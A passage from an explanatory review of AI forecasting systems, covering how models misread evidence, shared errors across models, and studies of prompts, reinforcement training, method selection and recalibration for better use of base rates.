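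The models used coins that go through the gold coin's production process as their reference class. But any coin with Trump's likeness would have resolved the question Yes, so a careful forecaster would have listed the candidate coins and estimated each one separately. If the gold coin had a 10% chance of appearing in time and the $1 coin had a 30% chance, and the two were independent, the probability of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Applying the gold coin's 10% to both gives 19%.

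Treasury officials had confirmed in October 2025 that they were considering a $1 coin with Trump's portrait, so a forecaster could have known that a second candidate existed, but the fast track was not public. A good forecast on July 1 might therefore have been 40% or 50%, but not 90%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models matched evidence to questions by topic rather than by the exact event. Karkar and Chopra describe a more extreme case, in which they asked a model whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that recruits around then each year. It was then given news excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and it switched to No because registration for the show opens months earlier.

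### Promises and patterns

FutureSearch's *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger review of misread evidence. The study tested agents on 1,417 questions from October 2025, using a stored collection of web pages. Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the weakest forecasts from the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these had the worst scores, and others had done much worse than a stronger system FutureSearch had built.

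The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts (18%), counting only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. They judged most of the others to be high quality despite their poor scores. The review covered only forecasts that scored poorly, so it could not find any that were right for the wrong reasons.

One of the 24 concerned whether ASUU, a Nigerian university lecturers' union, would declare a new nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, too early to count, and its president had said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent gave a 72% probability, citing this statement and the union's record of following warning strikes with indefinite ones, but no such strike happened.

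At the same press conference, the president also said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. The agent read and noted this but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30%, noting that talks had made progress on five of seven demands and that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike.

The other detailed case went wrong in the opposite direction. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. The agent gave a 30% chance, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled a vote that year without holding one. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the government wanted the bill as a showpiece. The house passed it on October 29, 12 days before the summit opened.

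The agent's first run made 17 searches, none of which mentioned the summit, so it failed partly because it didn't retrieve the relevant evidence. In the second run, the agent found the connection but still gave only 35%, while FutureSearch's system gave 70%.

Gaganyaan and the Brazilian bill had both missed earlier dates, but that record was a good guide only for Gaganyaan. The summit gave Brazil's government a reason to act by a fixed date, which it had lacked for the earlier scheduled votes. Nothing comparable required ISRO to launch by September 15, and safety reviews gave it reasons to wait. Before relying on a run of delays, a forecaster should ask whether anyone now has a stronger reason to avoid delay than before.

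Liptay and colleagues also list errors in the forecasting itself. Agents extrapolated a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, or moved from a good forecast to a more cautious one. They also argued against the most extreme version of an outcome, then lowered the probability of a milder version that would have been enough to resolve the question. On the strike question, for example, a forecaster might show that an eight-month strike was unlikely, although seven days would have resolved the question as Yes.

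### Good sources and wrong answers

If models often misread evidence, citing good sources should be only a weak sign of a good forecast. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldReasoner*, a benchmark of 345 resolved questions. After each question resolved, an AI agent collected sources and built a graph of the events that led to the outcome. The researchers then compared these with the sources that six models cited in their forecasts on 120 of the questions. In some runs, the models also had to draw their own graph of causes.

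| Setting and measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search only: cited sources that were relevant | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph: cited sources that were relevant | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph: key events that the model identified | 10.8% | 8.0% |

With search alone, relevant sources were almost as common in incorrect forecasts as in correct ones, so a relevant citation had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04 in favour of a correct forecast. The difference was larger when the models also drew graphs, but accuracy was lower, at 64.4% compared with 68.8% for search alone and 58.7% without tools.

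These comparisons are rough. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked in the reference graphs and found factual errors in 23%. The agent that built the graphs also had access to the outcomes, so it may have left out sources with evidence against them. That would make correct forecasts look better supported than they were.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *ForeSci*, a set of 500 tasks about the direction of AI research. Models had to choose, for example, which line of work would gain momentum, using only papers published before a cutoff date. The answers came from later papers. On average, agents that researched in several steps tied their decisions to the evidence better than a simple search system did, but they matched later developments only slightly better than models with no search at all.

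One answer scored 0.892 out of 1 for how well the evidence supported it but 0.200 for agreement with what happened. It ranked work on testing embodied AI, such as robots, last on the grounds that the tools were immature and the work should wait. The reference answer used the same fact but ranked that work first, because the lack of good tests was the main bottleneck.

Tian and colleagues call this "evidence-decision decoupling". They found that an answer can have the wrong scope, confuse a cause with a symptom, recommend the wrong kind of action, or aim at the wrong time horizon. The further an answer departed from the reference decision in these ways, the less it agreed with later developments (ρ = −0.61 in one sample). Some of that correlation is built in, because both measures compare the answer with a reference decision. The benchmark also counts a good research idea as wrong if nobody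 pursued it.

### Errors that models share

Averaging several forecasts reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose the right probability is 60%, and eight models each have an independent random error of about 10 points, plus a shared error of 20 points because they all read the same misleading article. A single model's expected Brier score is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 worse than that of a 60% forecast. Averaging all eight reduces the random part to 0.1²/8, so the gap shrinks only to about 0.041, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.04.

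The *Moana* forecasts show this limit. Every model answered between 0.72 and 0.99, so any average of them was also in that range and had a Brier score of at least 0.52. Some forecasting systems push an average further from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster has different evidence. That theory doesn't hold if the models have all read the same consensus, and on a question like this, pushing 0.85 to 0.95 worsens the score from 0.72 to 0.90.

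Averaging would have helped more on the Gaganyaan question, where only half of the models relied on the launch window. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, the mean of four agents scored 0.125, better than the best single agent's 0.130. The gain is modest, perhaps because the agents were trained on much of the same text and searched the same pages.

Running the same model again removes even less error. Liptay and colleagues had the Opus agent forecast 200 hard questions eight times each. On 89 of them (45%), all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Not all of these were mistakes, since an event with a true chance of 20% happens one time in five. The researchers had also chosen the questions partly because an earlier model scored badly on them.

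A forecast based on a different kind of evidence is more useful for exposing a shared error than another forecast based on the same articles. For the film, that evidence was the record of how large the errors in past industry forecasts had been.

### What to check in a rationale

Readers can catch some of these errors without knowing the subject. They can start by noting the date and named source of each fact that changed the forecast. In the Gaganyaan case, this would have shown that the launch window was unofficial and older than a statement from the person in charge. A rationale that relies on the older or less official of two conflicting statements should explain why.

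The original wording is also worth checking, because conditions tend to disappear in summaries. The union president's remark that there would be "no going back" applied only if the union decided to go ahead. The rationale should keep words such as "if", "may" and "aims to" from the source, and the probability should reflect them.

Another check is to compare the subject of each fact with the subject of the question. If the rationale is "the coin will take months" but the question is about "a coin", the rationale has probably left out a way for the answer to be Yes. The same comparison works for dates and amounts, such as a seven-day strike rather than an indefinite one.

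Readers should also look for evidence that the rationale mentions and then dismisses. The models called the pessimistic *Moana* forecasts a tail risk, which implied a low probability, but supporting that probability required a record of past misses.

Finally, the rationale should name the most likely way for the forecast to be wrong. Discussion of how the forecast could be wrong was prominent in 38% of the rationales from FutureSearch's stronger system, compared with 10% for the Opus agent. The stronger system wrote to a fixed structure, which may explain some of the difference. Naming a possible error is useful only if it is specific, because "unexpected events could intervene" fits any forecast, while "the Mint could release a different coin first" would have given the model something to search for.

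## Prompts, training and methods meant to improve the use of base rates

The easiest way to try to prevent these errors is to tell the model how to forecast. In the Good Judgment Project, less than an hour of training improved human volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11%, and a prompt can give a model much the same advice in two sentences.

### What prompts change

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers, 2025) tested such advice on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench under 38 prompts. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added something to it, such as an instruction to consider how often similar events had happened and then look at the details. The models had no search tools, so any base rate they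 used came from memory.

With 37 comparisons, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no prompt had any effect. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises each p-value to allow for the number of tests. They planned two analyses in advance. The main one accounts for correlation between forecasts on the same question. The simpler one treats the roughly 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, although they cover only 100 questions, and so makes small differences look more certain than they are.

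| Added instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Corrected p | Change, simpler analysis | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among similar cases | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first, then adjust | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | 0.57 | −0.009 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | <0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |
| Propose, evaluate and select answers | +0.033 | <0.001 | +0.028 | 0.01 |

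(The paper's main table also lists a larger set of adjusted p-values, such as 0.77 for the base-rate prompt. Judging by its z-scores, those apply the correction twice. One correction gives the values above, and the conclusion is the same.)

Only the two harmful prompts had a clear effect in both analyses. The base-rate prompt improved scores by 0.011, which is about 5% of the models' typical score of 0.215 and not far below what the volunteers gained from training. But its effect varied so much between forecasts (standard deviation 0.106) that it would take about 370 independent questions for a gain of that size to be two standard errors from zero. The results are therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none.

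Some of the apparent benefit may also come from lowering forecasts overall, rather than from using reference classes. The two base-rate prompts produced the lowest average forecasts of the 38 prompts, about 43%, compared with 45% for the control. The five prompts with the highest averages all did worse than the control. If 35% of the questions resolved Yes, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.0045, or roughly 40% of the base-rate prompt's gain, without any new information about individual questions.

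The Bayesian prompt moved the models' forecasts an average of 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The forecasts became more extreme, though the models were no better informed. This is consistent with Murphy's later finding that forecasts based on a model's explicit likelihood ratios did worse than those based on a written summary of the evidence.

In a second study, the researchers added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. Asking for the base rate first and then for step-by-step reasoning changed the score by 0.000. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asks for odds and then for new odds under several related assumptions, made the score worse by 0.023. After correction, no prompt significantly improved the score.

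All of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but a newer test had a similar result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 to predict the size of the effects that economics studies would find. One alternative prompt told them to consider the relevant literature through a structured reference class, and another told them to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither improved accuracy consistently across models. Predicting the size of an effect differs from predicting whether an event will happen, so a base-rate prompt might still help on other questions, but nobody has shown a reliable gain from changing only the prompt's wording.

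### An assistant that neglected base rates

People can also get this advice through a model. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online participants to forecast six year-end quantities, such as the closing value of a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Each participant could consult one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The "superforecasting" assistant was instructed to find reference classes, start from their base rates and then adjust. The "noisy" assistant was instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group's chatbot ran on an older, weaker model and was instructed not to forecast.

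The table gives average errors (lower is better), scaled to make the six questions comparable. The last column uses each group's median forecast instead of individual forecasts.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question | Group median, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

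Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants beat the control, by 24% and 28%. The difference between them was not significant (p = .39), so neglecting base rates did not seem to do any harm.

Much of this comes from one question, which asked for bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Some participants seem to have answered with something like bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. The median answer from users of the noisy assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than the others, and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant was better than the noisy one (p = .02). The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this interpretation is plausible but unconfirmed.

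Even the original tie would not show that base rates are useless. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the superforecasting assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions. On Mediterranean arrivals, for example, it was 20% too high, while the noisy one was 471% too high. Participants evidently did not adopt every number they read. The comparison with the control group does not isolate the effect of base rates either, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and gave no forecasts. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether either assistant is more helpful than no chatbot at all.

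The noisy assistant improved individual forecasts but made the group's median worse than the control's (last column). When many people consult an assistant that errs in one direction, pooling their forecasts no longer cancels their errors.

### Training on resolved questions

Training changes the model itself, using questions that have already resolved as feedback. The simplest form is imitation, which Ye and colleagues used in *Forecast-Dojo*. They had a large Qwen model research and forecast 1,028 past events at 3,965 forecast dates, then trained a smaller Qwen model to reproduce those records. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score, summed over all the options, fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771, which is much better than the untrained model and only slightly worse than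 the trained one, so the model may mainly have learned to look things up and to stop being confidently wrong.

*AlphaBet* trains the model on question outcomes. For each question and forecast date, the model makes 16 separate attempts, each with its own searches, reading and calculations. The reward for each attempt is the negative of its Brier score, minus a penalty if the answer is in the wrong format. If the event happens, a 70% forecast receives −0.18 and a 50% forecast receives −0.50. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward. It then makes the steps in above-average attempts, from the first query to the final number, more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

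GRPO normally also divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which is harmless when answers are simply right or wrong but distorts probability forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the 16 attempts all give answers close to that. Their scores differ about four times as much if the event does not happen as they do if it happens. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the training signal four times as much when the event does not happen. According to the formula Ye and colleagues derive, training then pushes the forecast towards 94%.

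Their experiment matched this. The Brier score at the end of training was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was right stayed about the same, so someone who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

After training with the full method, GLM-4.5-Air had a Brier score of 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, compared with 0.731 before. On FutureX it scored 0.528, compared with 0.612 before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 0.624 and 0.497 with the same tools. A version of the method trained on only one forecast date per event, instead of several, scored worse, at 0.668. The extra dates improved the score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but by 0.017 in the last three days, when the news had often almost settled the outcome.

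Part of the trained model's advantage appeared before it read any evidence. Given only the question, the original GLM scored 0.801 and the trained version 0.765 (lower is better). Equal probabilities score 0.771, so training had mostly removed unjustified confidence rather than given the model good base rates for these events.

It is unclear whether the instruction to set the outside view first still matters after such training. The experiments varied the dates, the memory and the reward, but always kept the instruction in the prompt. The reward depends on the final probabilities, so training would reinforce stating a base rate only if that improved them, and the model could still state one without using it. Running the trained model with and without the instruction would help settle this.

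### Rewarding the process

Outcomes are a noisy signal of which forecasting method is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one method correctly estimates 70% while another ignores the evidence and answers 50%. The first method has a better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25, but it scores worse whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes about 84 such questions before the average difference is two standard errors from zero.

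In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), Chai, Liao and colleagues checked 150 research records on 30 open Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. Forecasts with such errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them.

They therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model without using outcomes. The model can stop at any point to condense its findings into a short belief state, discard the raw search results and start a new stage of research. Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each stage on how well the Qwen model chose its searches, treated its sources, separated facts from assumptions, justified its probabilities and kept its records. The score is normally between 0 and 1, but it is −1 if the stage contains a fatal error, such as an invented fact or a forecast for the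 wrong date. Unlike a Brier score, this reward can directly penalise a base rate that has no source.

| Version | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model, ordinary search | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original model with belief states | – | 0.193 |
| After training by imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After training on the process scores | 0.151 | 0.147 |
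| GPT-5.5, ordinary search | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market | – | 0.134 |

These are ordinary Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. The last stage of training helped on both sets, and the small model beat GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 did not have the belief states. The size of the gain is uncertain. Chai and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO on the same process scores, and it reached only 0.176 on ForecastBench and 0.160 on Polymarket. On FutureX, the best version in the table did no better than the one trained by imitation. The experiment does not separate better use of base rates from better searching or record-keeping.

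### Counting, searching, reasoning or copying the price

A system that reasons at length about every question may do worse than one that picks the right source of evidence for each. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared several methods on ForecastBench questions. One counts past cases. To forecast whether a statistic will be higher in 30 days, it takes the share of earlier 30-day intervals in which the statistic rose and moves that share somewhat towards 50%. It requires at least 20 intervals. Another method gathers stored evidence from four kinds of search and combines it by formula. A third copies the general design of the AIA Forecaster, a published system that pools several agents, and relies heavily on the market price when there is one.

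Wang also built a rule that picks a method for each question based on features such as how much history exists, whether a market price is available and how far away the deadline is. One version used fixed thresholds from a July 2024 question set, while the other changed its thresholds as later sets resolved. The stress test covered 16 question sets from March to December 2025.

| Method | Average Brier score |
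|---|---|
| Rule with updated thresholds | 0.1839 |
| Counting past cases only | 0.1841 |
| Searching stored evidence only | 0.1848 |
| Choice by type of source, set by hand | 0.1863 |
| Rule with fixed thresholds | 0.1867 |
| Whatever worked best for each source in 2024 | 0.1940 |
| Copy of the AIA Forecaster's design | 0.2054 |

The rule with updated thresholds did best by 0.0002, which could easily be chance. Simple counting was almost as good as choosing between methods. The worst way to choose was to use, for each source, the method that had won on one earlier question set. Each source had too few questions to show which method was better, so this resembles the mistake of using too narrow a reference class.

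Results differed by source across 1,077 forecasts from one question set. Counting did better than the copy of the AIA Forecaster on questions about armed conflict (0.111 against 0.154) and on questions drawn from Wikipedia. On Polymarket questions, the method that relied on the price did better, scoring 0.017 against 0.021 for counting. On share prices, counting scored 0.251 and the other method 0.249, about the same as answering 50% every time. No method helps much on share prices because the price already reflects what traders know.

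Choosing the best method for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.120, but most of that apparent improvement comes from knowing the outcomes. Suppose one method always answers 40% and another always answers 60% on fair coin flips. Each has an expected score of 0.26, but picking the better answer after each flip scores 0.16. Picking the best method for each source in hindsight scored 0.1844, barely better than the fixed-threshold rule's 0.1846 on that set.

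The components in these tests are fixed formulas, not language models, so the tests do not show when a current model should reason. Language models can add something to simple methods, as Murphy's belief-state system did on dataset questions. But that system's lead over the market price could be due to chance, and every model in *Forecast-Dojo* trailed the market. When a liquid market exists, a forecaster should therefore start from its price and depart from it only for a specific fact that traders have probably not taken into account.

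Searching again is more useful when new evidence has appeared since the last forecast. Ye and colleagues estimated how much new evidence appeared between one forecast date and the next. Models with tools improved their Brier scores by 0.071 over the intervals with the most new evidence and by 0.007 over those with the least. Improvement also correlated more strongly with the amount of new evidence a model recorded (ρ = 0.74) than with the number of searches it ran (0.31) or articles it opened (0.49). When little has changed, carrying notes forward saves money. With a notebook, GPT-5.5's cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90, with no clear change in accuracy.

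In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after they reviewed each other's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not. Giving the models extra background information had no effect.

### Recalibrating afterwards

A developer can also correct a forecaster's probabilities without changing the forecaster. The usual method, *Platt scaling*, rescales and shifts the log odds to fit past outcomes, as Murphy's system does. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%, but leaves 50% unchanged.

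Pushing probabilities towards 0% and 100% helps a forecaster whose probabilities are too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) got its lowest Brier score by averaging several forecasts and then applying Platt scaling, which made this correction. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, because the correction changes the score less for forecasts already near 0% or 100%. If the event happens, moving a forecast from 70% to 78% improves the score by 0.04, while the same correction moves 95% to 99% and improves it by only 0.002.

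The gain from recalibration depends on the forecaster. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. It hardly changed how well any model ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones.

That limit applies to any correction of this kind, because the correction gives every 85% forecast the same new value. Suppose a forecaster answers 85% for each of 100 drugs. For 80 drugs, 85% is right, and 68 win approval by the deadline. For the other 20, the forecaster's search missed a new target date, and only one wins approval by the deadline. In total, 69 of the 100 drugs win approval in time, so recalibration lowers every forecast to 69%, and the Brier score improves from 0.240 to 0.214. A forecaster who had found the new dates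 and answered 85% for the first group and 5% for the second would have scored 0.112.

Recalibration therefore recovers only a fifth of the loss. It also makes the 80 sound forecasts worse, since they are now 69% when the correct probability is 85%. On a calibration chart, the recalibrated forecasts would still look perfectly calibrated.

The correction can also go out of date. Wang fitted Platt scaling on the human-written July 2024 questions and applied it to questions a language model wrote in October 2025. This worsened the Brier score of the hand-set choice of methods from 0.185 to 0.188. A separate correction for each source, sometimes fitted on as few as 20 questions, worsened it to 0.200. A bias measured on one set of questions may come more from those questions than from the forecaster.

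### A working order

Someone building a forecaster can take these steps in order, and someone reviewing one can check them in the same order.

1. **Match the count to the resolution rule.** In the drug example, this changed the base rate from 91.8% to about 67%, more than any later choice of reference class did.
2. **Pick the method by the kind of question.** Use code to count past cases when a long record exists, as Wang's results on armed conflict support. When a liquid market exists, start from its price, which beat every model in *Forecast-Dojo*.
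3. **Search for facts that would overturn the starting number.** Search raised the scores of all eight models on FABench, and no later step can restore a fact that the search missed.
4. **Ask a different model to review the forecast.** Reviews by copies of the same model brought no benefit.
5. **Test a new prompt on several hundred questions before adopting it.** The base-rate prompt's gain was too small to confirm on 100 questions, and the Bayesian prompt, which sounds just as sensible, did harm.
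6. **If training, use questions that resolved after the model's own training data ends.** Score the probabilities and not just the top choice, and compare the result with equal probabilities for every option.
7. **Recalibrate last, and check the correction on later questions.** Leave it out if it does not improve them, as happened in Wang's test.
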